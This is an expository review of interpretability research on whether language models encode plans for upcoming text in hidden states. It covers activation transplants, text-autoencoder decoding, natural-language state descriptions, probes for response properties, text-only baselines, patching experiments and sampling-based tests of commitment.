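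*ParaScopes* looks for the content of the whole next paragraph. It builds on a 2024 paper with the same first author, *Extracting Paragraphs from LLM Token Activations*, which used a more limited version of the transplant. The newer experiments mostly use Llama 3.2 3B, a small open chat model. The researchers had it write up to a million texts from synthetic prompts and saved its hidden states at the token that marks a paragraph break. They then tried two ways of recovering the next paragraph from the state at the break.

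The first is a transplant, much like the one in *Future Lens*. The researchers give the model a prompt containing only a start marker and a paragraph break. They replace the break's states at every layer with those saved from the original text, then let the model write up to 128 tokens. This requires no training, and the model receives no other information about the original text.

The second uses SONAR, a text autoencoder. Its encoder compresses a piece of text into a vector of 1,024 numbers, and its decoder turns such a vector back into text. The researchers encoded 100,000 of the paragraphs that Llama had written. They then trained a linear map to predict each paragraph's vector from Llama's activations at the break before it, in the last 12 of its 28 layers. For a new text, the map predicts a vector and SONAR's decoder turns it into a paragraph.

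To interpret the scores, the researchers also generated paragraphs with known amounts of information. Without any transplant, the model continued from the empty prompt alone, from the empty prompt plus the first one, five or ten tokens of the real paragraph, and from the full original context. The table compares all of these with the original paragraph. Cosine similarity is calculated from vectors that a model produces for each text, and is higher when two texts are closer in meaning. The other two columns are ratings by GPT-4o-mini. A dash marks a figure that the paper's text does not give.

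| How the paragraph was produced | Mean cosine similarity | Related subject or closer | Shared details with supporting facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty prompt | 0.20 | 4% | – |
| Transplanted state | 0.43 | 43% | 15% |
| Linear map and SONAR | 0.55 | 76% | 3% |
| First 5 tokens revealed | 0.50 | – | 17% |
| First 10 tokens revealed | – | 51% | – |
| Full context | 0.82 | 99% | 79% |

Both methods recover far more than an empty prompt does, but far less than the full context allows. The linear map is better at recovering the general subject, and the transplant is better at recovering specifics. The researchers summarise this as a lookahead of five to ten tokens, meaning that the regenerated paragraph resembles the original about as closely as one written from its first five to ten tokens, not that those tokens can be read from the state. How much information this represents depends on the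 paragraph, since five tokens such as "In conclusion, the concept" reveal almost nothing about what follows. The paper also notes that such similarity models give extra weight to the opening of a text, which favours any method that gets the first words right.

In one sample, the original paragraph begins "Understanding your migraine triggers". The transplant's paragraph also began with "Understanding" but was about the importance of sleep, as one would expect if the state mostly determined the next token and the model then wrote whatever usually follows it. The linear map's paragraph was about migraines. Another original describes a 2015 poetry conference in Toronto. The transplant produced a template with blanks for the year, the location and the speakers, so the state had apparently conveyed that the paragraph would describe a conference, but not which one. The linear map also described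 a poetry conference, but placed it in Cologne in 2019.

Beating the empty-prompt baseline is weak evidence of planning, because a state that encoded only the subject of the text so far would score far above 4%. A paragraph in an article about migraines, for example, is usually about migraines. To distinguish the next paragraph's subject from the current one's, the researchers ran a second experiment on Gemma 2 9B with texts that changed topic at the break. In one text, the first paragraph was about blockchain and the second about ancient Mayan architecture. They transplanted the states from each token within ten positions of the break, generated 64 continuations for each, and measured their similarity to the second paragraph.

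Averaged over 20 pairs of topics, the similarity was 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. While the model was writing the first paragraph, its states showed almost no sign of the second topic, although the instructions had already named it. The researchers call the model relatively myopic and suggest that it forms its plan for a paragraph just in time. This fits the point that a transformer gains little by storing what it can look up in the prompt later. The rise at the break also means that the state there represents the coming subject, not only the subject of the text before it.

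They also replaced ordinary tokens near the break with an extra break. An extra break five tokens before the real one had a similarity of 0.45 to the second paragraph, against about 0.12 for ordinary tokens before the break. The similarity was 0.62 at the real break and 0.31 at an extra break five tokens after it. Results varied widely between tokens, and the researchers conclude that a break can make the model turn to the next topic in some cases but not in general. When it does, the model is probably retrieving the topic from its instructions at the break, since the states just before it showed so little of the topic. A marker that opens the assistant's turn may work similarly, because it also marks the end of one stretch of text and the start of another.

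A third experiment tested which layers matter. The prompt asked for a paragraph on cleaning a house and then one on either polycystic kidney disease or monster trucks. The researchers combined the lower layers of one break state with the upper layers of the other and checked which topic the model wrote about. In a 42-layer model, the first 25 layers made little difference. Layers 25 to 35 had the largest effect, and the effect jumped again at the output layer, which the researchers attribute to that layer's direct control over the first generated token. This again places information about later text in the upper middle layers, below those that mainly determine the next token.

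The most relevant test for chat models uses the state at the newline after the prompt, before the reply begins. A larger model read each reply and wrote an outline of it, and the researchers trained the linear map to predict that outline from the state. The decoded outline matched the real one at least moderately in subject in 54% of cases, but shared even minimal details with it in only 24%. For a reply about *Homo floresiensis*, a small extinct human species, the decoded outline began with the discovery of "small-scale dinosaurs". The state seems to contain the reply's general subject, much of which the prompt already gives, but little of its structure. The researchers note that a model of this size may not plan an entire reply, or may store its plan in a form that a linear map cannot read.

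### How much the decoder adds

All of these methods are hard to interpret because a decoder can add content that the state doesn't contain. If the state contains only "migraine", a language model can still write a reasonable paragraph about triggers and symptoms, which will resemble the original because paragraphs about migraines are similar. *ParaScopes* acknowledges that a sufficiently complex probe might infer a plan that is not present.

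One control is to run the same decoder without the state. The empty prompt does this for the transplant, and it scores low, so Llama is not producing the right subject by chance. Another control is to keep the decoder weak. The map to SONAR is linear, and a network with 8,192 hidden units was not appreciably better, so the result does not depend on a powerful probe. But even a linear map can learn what kind of paragraph usually follows a given kind of text, and SONAR's decoder will turn a vague vector into fluent sentences with a city and a date.

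The next control is to give a decoder the prompt instead of the state, since the prompt determines the state. If another model does equally well from the text alone, successful decoding from the state is weak evidence that the first model computed anything in advance. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) applied this control to methods that describe hidden states in words. On some of the tasks researchers had used to evaluate these methods, the descriptions added nothing beyond what the describing model could get from the input alone.

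A related problem is text inversion, in which a decoder reconstructs the nearby text from the state and then answers from the reconstruction. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes this as the usual objection to any method that reads states in natural language, and limits the problem in one of its experiments. Researchers fine-tuned copies of a model to hint at different secret words without ever saying them, then gave the copies identical prompts. A decoder that only reconstructed the prompt would give the same answer for every copy, so one that finds the right word for each must be using other information in the states. This design depends on the secret being in the weights, so it doesn't carry over easily to planning, where one model's state at the end of a given prompt is always the same.

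### Decoders that describe a state in words

Since 2024, researchers have trained language models to describe another model's states. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026), in *LatentQA*, trained a copy of Llama-3 8B to answer questions about states from the original model. The training data pair an instruction such as "Imagine you are a pirate" with an ordinary question, such as what colour the sky is. The trained copy, or decoder, receives states from layer 15 and learns to answer questions about the coming reply, for instance that the assistant will speak like a pirate. Because the decoder could simply read "pirate" from the instruction's own states, the researchers sometimes withheld those and supplied only the states of the question that followed, which can still contain the persona because the model attends to the instruction while processing the question.

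One test of the decoder used conversations in which a hidden instruction told the model to pretend to be a famous person. The decoder received only the states from the user's messages, while GPT-4 received the text of the messages and replies but not the hidden instruction. The decoder identified the persona more accurately than GPT-4, by 2.7 percentage points on an easy set and 18.7 points on a hard set made up only of scientists. In one case, the replies hinted at a codebreaker, which fits both Alan Turing and Claude Shannon, and the decoder identified Shannon. This shows that states at the user's words contain information that will shape the reply and that a reader of the conversation cannot see. However, that information was in the hidden instruction, so the model only had to carry it forward. The decoder also read the states of many tokens, so the result is weaker evidence about what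 any one state contains.

Activation oracles are a more general version of the same idea. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua et al., 2025) added further training tasks, including one in which the decoder predicts the text before and after the states it receives. This task rewards reconstructing the earlier text (text inversion) as well as predicting what comes next. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) identifies problems with this task and with the *LatentQA* data, and reports that text inversion makes such decoders hard to evaluate. The decoder might correctly describe a coming reply by reconstructing the question and answering it.

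Natural language autoencoders do not need labelled answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together. One describes a single state in words, and the other tries to rebuild the state from the description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. The trained systems recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the original states. However, a description can be good enough to reconstruct or identify a state without accurately describing what the state contains. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system by Chalnev, whose descriptions picked out the right state among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet simple linear probes were better at classifying the same states.

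Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their method at the newline after the first line of a rhyming couplet. The line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude Opus 4.6 completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the newline, before the model had written any of the second line, the method's description already mentioned a rabbit several times. It also included quoted lines of verse that did not exist. The researchers found such inventions common, and recommend trusting a description's general themes over its details, especially when a theme recurs at neighbouring tokens.

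They then tested whether the model used the information they had found. They edited the description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese", and converted both versions back into states. They used the difference between the two states as a steering vector, adding it at the newline only. With strong enough steering, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although the steering worked only about half the time and some completions were odd. This is better evidence than the description alone, because changing the state at one token changed a word several tokens later. But the edit put the word "mouse" into the description, and the researchers acknowledge that the vector may simply have made "mouse" more likely wherever it could appear. The altered second line, "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse", no longer rhymes with "grab it".

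## Predicting properties of a whole response before it is written

A decoder that writes sentences can add content that the hidden state does not contain. A probe that outputs only a number or a category avoids this problem, and researchers can check its prediction against the model's actual reply. Dong and colleagues trained such probes on six properties of whole responses and could predict all six from hidden states. Their results are the main evidence for interpreting the final-token state as a plan. However, a probe could get similar scores from the topic, difficulty or format of the prompt, and their experiments do not rule this out.

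### Six properties, eight models

For each property, Dong and colleagues wrote a prompt that would make the property vary between replies. They trained the probes on one dataset and also tested them on a second of the same kind.

| Property | Task for the model | Training dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | Respond to a general request | UltraChat | AlpacaEval |
| Number of reasoning steps | Solve a maths problem in numbered steps | GSM8K | MATH |
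| Story animal | Continue a story with a sentence that introduces an animal | TinyStories | ROCStories |
| Multiple-choice answer | Explain briefly, then choose one of five options | CommonsenseQA | SocialIQA |
| Correctness | Analyse an exam question, then choose an answer | MedMCQA | ARC-Challenge |
| Factual stance | Discuss a statement, then agree with it or express doubt | CREAK | FEVER |

The paper's "answer confidence" label records only whether the model's final choice was right. Its factual-stance label records whether the model agreed with a true statement or declined to agree with a false one.

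The models were Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B, each in a chat version and a base version, which has had no training as an assistant. The prompts for the base models included worked examples of the task. Every model generated the most probable token at each step, so each prompt had exactly one reply and one label. The researchers discarded replies that revealed the property at the start, such as stories with an animal in the first two words. They kept only each model's four most common animals and balanced the classes, so random guessing would score about 0.25 on animals, 0.2 on multiple-choice answers and 0.5 on the last two properties.

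They tried probes with between one and 1,024 hidden units on every layer and reported the best combination of probe size and layer, averaged over three runs. They also enlarged the datasets by cutting replies off at random points before the key information appeared and saving the state there. If the correlations for length and reasoning steps include these mid-reply states, they may overstate what the state at the end of the prompt contains, because the text so far offers extra clues. For example, a state late in a solution can reveal how many steps are left.

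### How well the probes did

For length and reasoning steps, the table gives the range of Spearman correlations across the four models of each type. The correlation is 1 if the probe ranks the replies in exactly the right order and 0 if its ranking is unrelated to the real one.

| Property | Chat models, same dataset | Chat models, second dataset | Base models, same dataset | Base models, second dataset |
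|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.80–0.85 | 0.47–0.64 | 0.41–0.64 | 0.23–0.35 |
| Reasoning steps | 0.67–0.82 | 0.47–0.66 | 0.63–0.84 | 0.50–0.66 |

The probes for the other four properties scored above random guessing on both datasets. Dong and colleagues conclude that chat training strengthens the encoding of length and reasoning steps. Their results support this for length but not for reasoning steps. On reasoning steps, the base models did about as well as the chat models, and the base version of Qwen2 scored highest. On the second dataset, some probes ranked the replies better than they predicted the values. For the chat version of Llama-2, the Spearman correlation for steps was 0.47, but the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely predictions and true values follow a straight line, was 0.12.

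Scores stopped improving once the probes had about eight hidden units for correctness and stance, 16 for length and steps, and 32 for animals and multiple-choice answers. The researchers also tested length and animals on chat models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models gave better scores within each family, but not consistently across families.

Length and reasoning steps were most decodable in the middle layers and somewhat less decodable towards the top. Animals and multiple-choice answers were most decodable in later layers, while correctness and stance were about equally decodable in all layers after the first few. Dong and colleagues argue that the gradual build-up across layers reflects learned computation rather than simple statistical correlation. But a probe for the prompt's topic would also improve over the first layers, as attention brings the request into the last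 token's state.

The researchers then applied the animal and correctness probes at evenly spaced points in the reply, stopping before the animal's name in the stories. Accuracy started high, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. They interpret this as an initial overview, then a phase of word-by-word writing, then a recovery as the text so far makes the outcome clearer. The dip is compatible with a plan at the end of the prompt, because later positions can attend to that state without copying it. It is also compatible with no plan, because a state in the middle of a sentence may mostly encode the next few words. If most of the truncated training examples came from just before the key words, the probes were also trained least on the middle of a reply, which could contribute to the dip.

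Dong and colleagues also asked the models to predict properties of their own replies. For example, they told the chat models to estimate how many tokens their answer would contain. Base models did about as well as random guessing or worse, chat models did only slightly better, and the probes did far better than both. The researchers conclude that models encode more about their plans than they can report. A simpler explanation is that the probe learned from many examples of hidden states paired with reply lengths, while the model had no such feedback and may never have learned how many tokens its answers take. A text classifier trained on the same prompts and lengths might also have beaten the models' own estimates, without access to any hidden state.

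Dong and colleagues leave open whether the decoded information causes the response. They list intervention experiments as future work and say these are needed before anyone can rely on the representations to control a model.

### What a probe can learn from the prompt

A probe could succeed without a plan by using what Dong and colleagues call a first-token shortcut. For example, if a model answers yes-or-no questions in the language of the question, a probe could tell "oui" or "non" from "yes" or "no" just by detecting that the reply is about to begin in French. To prevent this, Dong and colleagues asked the model to explain before answering and discarded replies that revealed the property early. This stops the probe from relying on the first word of the reply, but it can still rely on the prompt.

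Each of the six properties has a plausible link to the prompt:

- **Length and reasoning steps:** a broad question such as why oceans matter to the global ecosystem invites a longer reply than a request for a date. A maths problem that mentions more quantities usually takes more steps.
- **Story animal:** a story that opens beside a pond makes a duck or a frog more likely.
- **Multiple-choice answer:** the question may already settle the answer, so the model could work it out before writing any explanation.
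- **Correctness:** obscure questions are harder, whatever the model writes.
- **Factual stance:** if a model agrees with most statements, the label mostly records whether the statement is true, which a probe might learn from the statement itself.

Three controls would help to separate a plan from these links. The most direct is a text-only baseline, which gives a classifier the words of the prompt instead of the hidden state. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), which probes for unsafe prompts, describes a simple version. Each prompt becomes a list of TF-IDF scores, one per word in the vocabulary, which record how often the word occurs and give more weight to rare words. The researchers trained a classifier of the same kind as the probe on these lists. They also tried pairs of words, short sequences of characters and the length of the prompt,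 and used the best of these, the character sequences, as their baseline.

Another check is a control task, which trains the probe on arbitrary labels that depend on the prompt but not on the reply, such as a random number for each topic. If the probe learns these nearly as well as the real labels, its score on the real ones reflects its own capacity to learn more than anything about the model.

As a third control, researchers can remove a suspected confound, such as prompt length, from the saved states and measure how much the probe's score drops. They can also remove or replace the decoded property while the model is writing. If the reply doesn't change, the model probably wasn't using what the probe found.

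Dong and colleagues ran none of these controls. They compared their probes with random guessing and with the models' own estimates, but neither comparison shows how well a classifier could do from the prompt text alone. The probes' small size makes it less likely that they learned arbitrary patterns, and the tests on a second dataset show that the scores do not come entirely from quirks of the first. But correlations between the prompt and the response can also carry over between datasets, since harder maths problems usually take more steps in both GSM8K and MATH.

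### Replacing the state in the story task

Hanna and Ameisen's patching experiment swapped states between story prompts that had led to different animals. It is a strong version of the third control because it replaces the last prompt token's entire state. The probes they trained beforehand, on 1,000 stories from TinyStories, used only states at that token, so they had no access to information from inside the reply. On Llama-3 8B, these probes had F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7, similar to the original scores, and this held at every layer except the first. The original animal result therefore does not depend on the truncated replies.

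The result was less consistent on other models. Probes on Qwen-3 8B and 32B scored close to 0.6, but those on the other Qwen-3 models, including the 14B, scored below 0.5. The Qwen-3 family therefore does not fit the pattern Dong and colleagues had found, in which scores rose with model size within a family.

Hanna and Ameisen replaced the first prompt's last-token states with the second prompt's at every layer, so the first word of the reply was certain to be the one the second prompt would have produced. Every later position that attended to the patched token also received the second prompt's states. Hanna and Ameisen considered more targeted interventions, such as changing only the direction a probe relies on, but replacing all the states covers any layer where the animal might be encoded.

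Even so, the second prompt's animal appeared in under 10% of cases on every model, and the animal changed at all in under 30%. Some of the matches may also be luck, because a changed reply that drew one of the other three common animals at random would match the second prompt a third of the time. The new first word could also make a different animal more likely without any stored choice.

This counts against the planning interpretation because the probes had predicted the animal from the same state that was replaced. If the model had chosen an animal by the end of the prompt and relied on that state to store the choice, replacing the state should have changed the animal to the one predicted from the new state. A more natural explanation is that the state reflects the story's setting, which makes some animals more likely, and that the model chooses the animal later by attending to the story.

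Someone who thinks the model plans its response could argue that the earlier tokens, which the patch left unchanged, outweighed the patched one. Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that if several features determine the animal, an intervention would have to change all of them to have a strong effect. This argument is compatible with the model planning somewhere, but not with the claim that the final-token state holds the plan in a form that controls the response. Researchers could test the argument by replacing all the template tokens together, or by blocking later positions from reading the story sentence, so that other tokens would counteract the last token's state less.

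Hanna and Ameisen also argue from the text of the replies. In one example, Mia and her father are polishing their car when "a small, curious fox" runs into the garage. Many animals are small and curious, so the words before "fox" don't prepare for it. This is evidence against backward planning, which their definition of planning requires and which their circuit analysis did find for words like "accountant". It is not evidence against forward planning, since a model could select the fox early and still introduce it with generic words. The patching result is the relevant evidence for the claim that the state causes the later word.

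### Predicting correctness from the question alone

Since 2025, several groups have used hidden states from the end of the prompt to predict whether a model will answer correctly, and most have compared their probes with text-only baselines. Most report the AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

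Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, built a probe to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. They subtracted the model's average state on questions it got wrong from its average state on questions it got right, then scored new questions by their position along the resulting direction. They tested six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. As a text-only baseline, they trained classifiers on embeddings of each question, which are vectors from a separate OpenAI model that represent meaning. Trained and tested on trivia questions, the best text classifier predicted success slightly better than the probe did.

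On new kinds of question, the probe did better than every baseline, including the models' stated confidence. It beat the best baseline by 5 to 18 AUROC points on which country a city is in, 10 to 22 on the birth years of notable people, and 4 to 15 on Olympic medals. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the state contains information about the model's competence that is missing from the meaning of the question. This is plausible, because whether a model can correctly say when Thabo Mbeki was born depends on its training as well as on the question. But a state that encoded only whether the name was familiar would also predict correctness, without encoding anything about the coming reply. None of the methods worked on GSM8K, which requires reasoning in several steps and where a plan would presumably be most useful.

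Probes do better on maths when they are trained on it. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (*LLMs Encode Their Failures*, 2026) trained linear probes on states from the chat-template tokens at the end of the prompt and compared them with TF-IDF and question length. Their most informative test used GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that lets the user set how much it reasons before answering. The table gives the AUROC for predicting whether the most common of five answers would be correct, averaged over three maths datasets.

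| Reasoning effort | Model's success rate | Probe | TF-IDF | Question length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

The probe beat the text baselines at every level, but its accuracy fell as the model reasoned for longer and did better. One explanation is that longer reasoning makes the result depend more on text the model has not yet written, so the state at the end of the prompt predicts it less well. Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest instead that the signal remains but becomes harder for a linear probe to read, because a nonlinear probe scored 0.76 at high effort. However, the nonlinear probe did not recover the signal when they predicted how often the model would succeed over repeated attempts. Its rank correlation fell from 0.44 to 0.11, while the linear probe's fell from 0.58 to 0.40.

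They also compared two kinds of difficulty on about 4,000 competition problems with data on student performance. Across five model settings, the probes predicted difficulty for students with a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87, but predicted the model's own success rate with a correlation of only 0.40 to 0.64. The state therefore encodes how hard a problem is for people better than how well the model will do, as one would expect if much of the signal describes the prompt. However, the probes for the model's own success predicted its failures better than the student data did, so some of the signal is specific to the model.

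The apparent size of the effect can depend on the baseline. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) trained a probe on the hidden state at the last prompt token to predict whether Qwen3-4B's first attempt at each of 444 programming tasks would pass its tests. The probe's AUROC was 0.881, against 0.657 for a classifier that used only prompt length. Di Cicco then subtracted the fitted linear effect of prompt length from each of the state's 2,560 numbers and retrained the probe. Its AUROC was still 0.842, so prompt length does not explain most of the result.

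Length is a weak baseline, however, and Di Cicco did not test one that uses the words of the task. On programming tasks from the same benchmark, Lugoloobi and colleagues found that classifiers using only question length scored between 0.59 and 0.64, while the best TF-IDF classifier scored 0.86 and the best probe 0.91. The two studies used different models and definitions of success, so their figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that a text baseline would have closed much of the gap between Di Cicco's probe and the length baseline.

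Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, measured how much a probe gains from the hidden state beyond the text of the prompt. Many tests of correctness mix well-known facts with events after the model's training data ends, so a probe can do well just by detecting that a question mentions 2025. Kazei wrote 784 questions that also included obscure older facts, such as who won the Oscar for best actor in 1968, and scored each probe by its margin over the strongest of four text-only baselines. The most lenient baseline also received the question's expected difficulty.

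On Qwen3-1.7B, the state improved the prediction of correctness by 2.4 percentage points over all questions, within the noise. On the obscure questions, the probe did 2.5 points worse than the baseline. Kazei also notes that choosing the best of 29 layers gives a probe a small advantage over four baselines even when the state contains no extra information. But the results depend on the model. On two other sets of trivia questions, the probe for Llama 3.2 3B beat the prompt baselines by 21 to 25 points, and it kept about 81% of its lead over always guessing the more common outcome when Kazei tested it on different datasets. One possible reason is that Meta trained the Llama 3 models to refuse questions that they tend to answer confidently but wrongly. The reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no similar step.

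Kazei found a clearer signal for refusals. Among questions the model failed to answer correctly, the probe predicted whether it would admit ignorance or invent an answer, beating the strongest text baseline by 7.4 points on Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 points on Gemma 2 2B. This is a choice about the kind of reply, so it comes closer to a plan than correctness does. But the Qwen3 probe worked best at the last layer, where the state mainly determines the next token, and a refusal usually shows in its opening words. When Kazei pushed the state along the refusal direction, every reply opened like a refusal, but only about a third were actually refusals. Forcing the opening word without changing the state gave the same proportion. This suggests that the direction in Qwen3 controls how the reply starts.

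A probe that beats a text baseline does not by itself show that the hidden state encodes the response. The probes in *Structured but Silent* (2026) predict which capabilities a request calls for. On 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording, probes on Llama 3.1 8B chose the right category on the targeted measure 79% of the time, against about 62% for classifiers using word counts, word sequences or sentence embeddings. The probes clearly used more than the surface wording, but they predicted a property of the request, not of the response. A language model processes a prompt far more thoroughly than a word count does, so probes on its states should beat simple text baselines on many properties, whether or not the model is planning.

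Stronger baselines reduce the advantage further. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) uses a probe to predict when a model will be sensitive to shortcuts in physics problems. The probe beat TF-IDF by 0.11 AUROC, but it beat a predictor fitted to entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty, by only 0.033 (95% interval -0.074 to 0.141). The paper notes that probe studies commonly compare against random directions or surface features, which makes a probe look much better.

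To remove differences between prompts, researchers can compare a right and a wrong answer to the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) does this with a looped model, which runs its layers several times for each token. In cases where the first 48 tokens of reasoning did not yet state an answer, a probe on the prompt and those tokens predicted whether the eventual answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758. Across different questions, features of the question alone did about as well as the hidden states. Between two answers to the same question, the hidden states still gave some information about which was correct, and question difficulty cannot explain this. The comparison only works once the model has started writing. At the last prompt token, both answers share the same hidden state, so no probe there could tell which one the model was about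 to produce.

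## Whether the state holds one continuation or several

Continuations sampled from the same prompt share a hidden state at the last prompt token and differ only because of sampling. That state could help predict one particular outcome or only a distribution over several. Suppose a researcher asks a model to continue a story set beside a pond and samples 100 continuations. If 98 of them include a duck, the model is committed to a duck, and the outcome hardly depends on which tokens are sampled. If 40 include a duck, 35 a frog and 25 a fish, the prompt has settled only a distribution over animals, and the sampled tokens determine which one appears. A probe could then learn which animals the model might mention, but the state contains no choice among them. Even 98 ducks would not show that the state stores a duck, since the model could produce one each time by attending to the earlier mention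 of the pond.

Many probing experiments, including those of Dong and colleagues, cannot distinguish these cases because they label each prompt from a single reply, generated by taking the most probable token at every step. If that reply contains a duck in the second story, a probe that predicts "duck" is always scored as correct, even though sampled replies would contain a different animal 60% of the time.

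Asking the model what it had planned doesn't settle the question either. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) discusses a game in which a researcher tells a model to think of a secret number and later asks what it was. If the model answers 7, it may have arrived at 7 only after reading the second question, whose tokens produce a new state. One can show this by replaying the game with the most probable token at every step up to that question, then sampling the answer. The states before the question are identical in every replay, so if the answers differ, those states had not fixed the number.

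*When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) defines commitment without a probe. At each point in a reply, it takes the probabilities the model assigns to a fixed set of possible answers and checks whether one is ahead. A probe is then needed only to test whether the state encodes that lead. The paper calls the alternative, following the most probable tokens to see where they end, tautological, because the prompt already determines the final answer on that path, even at points where the model has done no work on it.

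### Many replies from one prompt

The most direct way to tell whether the state holds one continuation or several is to sample many replies to each prompt and compare their spread with what the state predicts. Research on reply length has gone furthest, because companies that run models want to know how much computing time each request will take. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Length Prediction*, sampled 16 replies to each prompt from Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. In six prompts they plotted, the longest reply was between two and four times the median length. They then trained a small network to predict the median length from the top-layer state at the last prompt token. The table gives the results for Qwen, in tokens.

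| | Maths | Coding | Long documents | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of a reply from its prompt's median | 32.9 | 25.2 | 57.2 | 56.1 |
| Error in the median: same guess for every prompt | 59.6 | 56.4 | 146.1 | 264.9 |
| Error in the median: separate model reading the prompt's text | 41.6 | 57.3 | 72.2 | 185.8 |
| Error in the median: final-token state | 30.4 | 31.8 | 51.4 | 113.6 |

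The state predicted the typical length better than the text model did, a kind of comparison missing from the original probing results. In the first row, even a perfect prediction of the median would miss an individual maths reply by about 33 tokens on average. Wang and colleagues treat this spread as a practical limit on accuracy, but the median is the same for every reply, so a better predictor could have a much smaller error. On chat, the state's error was twice the spread, so its predictions were far from even the centre of the distribution.

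The choice of label also affects how informative the state appears. When Wang and colleagues trained and tested a version of their predictor on one sampled length per prompt, its average error on Qwen rose from 60.7 to 80.9 tokens. Predictors trained on single lengths but tested against the median had an average error of 66.2 tokens, so most of the increase came from randomness in the test labels. Using a single sampled reply as the label thus makes the state look less informative than it is. Always taking the most probable token hides the variation in reply length. *How Much is Left?* (2026) describes its probe at the end of the prompt as estimating a typical length, not the length of the reply the model goes on to write. *Length Value Model* (2026) samples 64 replies per prompt and predicts their expected length.

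These predictors aim at the centre of the distribution. Wang and colleagues also trained one on the full histogram of the 16 lengths, but they scored only its median, so they did not test whether the state encodes how widely the lengths vary. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, did test for spread, using short answers to factual questions. They sampled ten answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and computed the entropy

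$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$. Ten answers of "Paris" give an entropy of 0, while five of "Paris" and five of "Rome" give 0.69. Linear probes on the state before the first word of the answer could predict whether a question's entropy would be high or low.

This is good evidence that the state encodes something about a distribution. But the answers were at most a sentence long, so much of the spread may be in the first few tokens. Also, no baseline used only the text of the question, which may be enough to predict scattered answers when the question is obscure.

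For tasks with a right answer, the model's success rate is another property of the distribution. Lugoloobi and colleagues estimated it from 50 sampled answers per question for the smaller Qwen models but only five for GPT-OSS-20B. Five answers give a coarse estimate, since a model that is right 90% of the time gets all five correct in 59% of cases and then looks the same as one that never fails. This may partly explain why their probes predicted success rates less well for GPT-OSS than for the Qwen maths models. They suggest that a single reply made of the most probable tokens is easier to predict than a majority vote over five sampled replies, because it is less noisy. Their maths results are mixed. Predicting the single reply gave an AUROC of 0.84, against 0.76 for the majority vote, with one Qwen model, 0.79 against 0.80 with another, and 0.68 against 0.85 with a third.

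During longer reasoning, the distribution over continuations can change abruptly. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) resampled GPT-3.5's replies from successive tokens and found single tokens at which the model jumped from low to high confidence in a final answer. *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* (Zur, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Llama-3.2 3B. One problem asked for the profit or loss on a book sold for 25.75, given that selling it for 27.50 makes a 10% profit. The correct answer is a 3% profit, and the model had a fair chance of reaching it until the 114th token, when it wrote "loss". After that it nearly always answered a 3% loss. The state at the end of the question could not have contained a commitment to that answer, because the outcome depended on a word sampled later.

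Zur and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict the whole distribution of final answers from the state at each token of the reasoning. They measured the mismatch by KL divergence, which is 0 for a perfect prediction. The probe on Llama's own states scored 0.11, and a probe on the states of another model, Gemma 2 2B, reading the same text scored 0.19. Always predicting the most common answer scored 0.85. Most of the information was therefore available from the text, and Llama's states added some more. The evidence is limited because it covers ten problems and the test tokens came from the same passages as the training tokens. Gemma is also the smaller model, which may account for part of the gap.

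### Paths the model could have written

A state that encodes a distribution might also contain the alternatives themselves. *Internal Planning in Language Models* tests whether a model that writes one correct answer also represents another it could have written. The researchers trained small transformers on two artificial tasks. In the first, the model completes strings that follow the rules of an invented grammar, where each token depends mostly on its neighbours. In the second, which resembles Bachmann and Nagarajan's maze, the model reads the links of a graph and writes a path from node 1 to node 2, with two intermediate nodes in the short version and four in the long one.

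In the grammar task, the states of a prompt at all layers below the top come to about 135,000 numbers. The researchers compressed them with an autoencoder that had to rebuild the states from one of 256 learned vectors, so that each prompt received a single code. A second autoencoder assigned one of 64 codes to the top-layer state at each later position. They then counted how often each pair of codes occurred together and computed the mutual information

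$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}.$$

The mutual information between the prompt's code $a$ and the later code $b$ is zero if knowing $a$ does not help to predict $b$. The codes lose most of the detail, so the researchers compare values only within an experiment. The method ranked the cases correctly on artificial data where the researchers knew the true mutual information.

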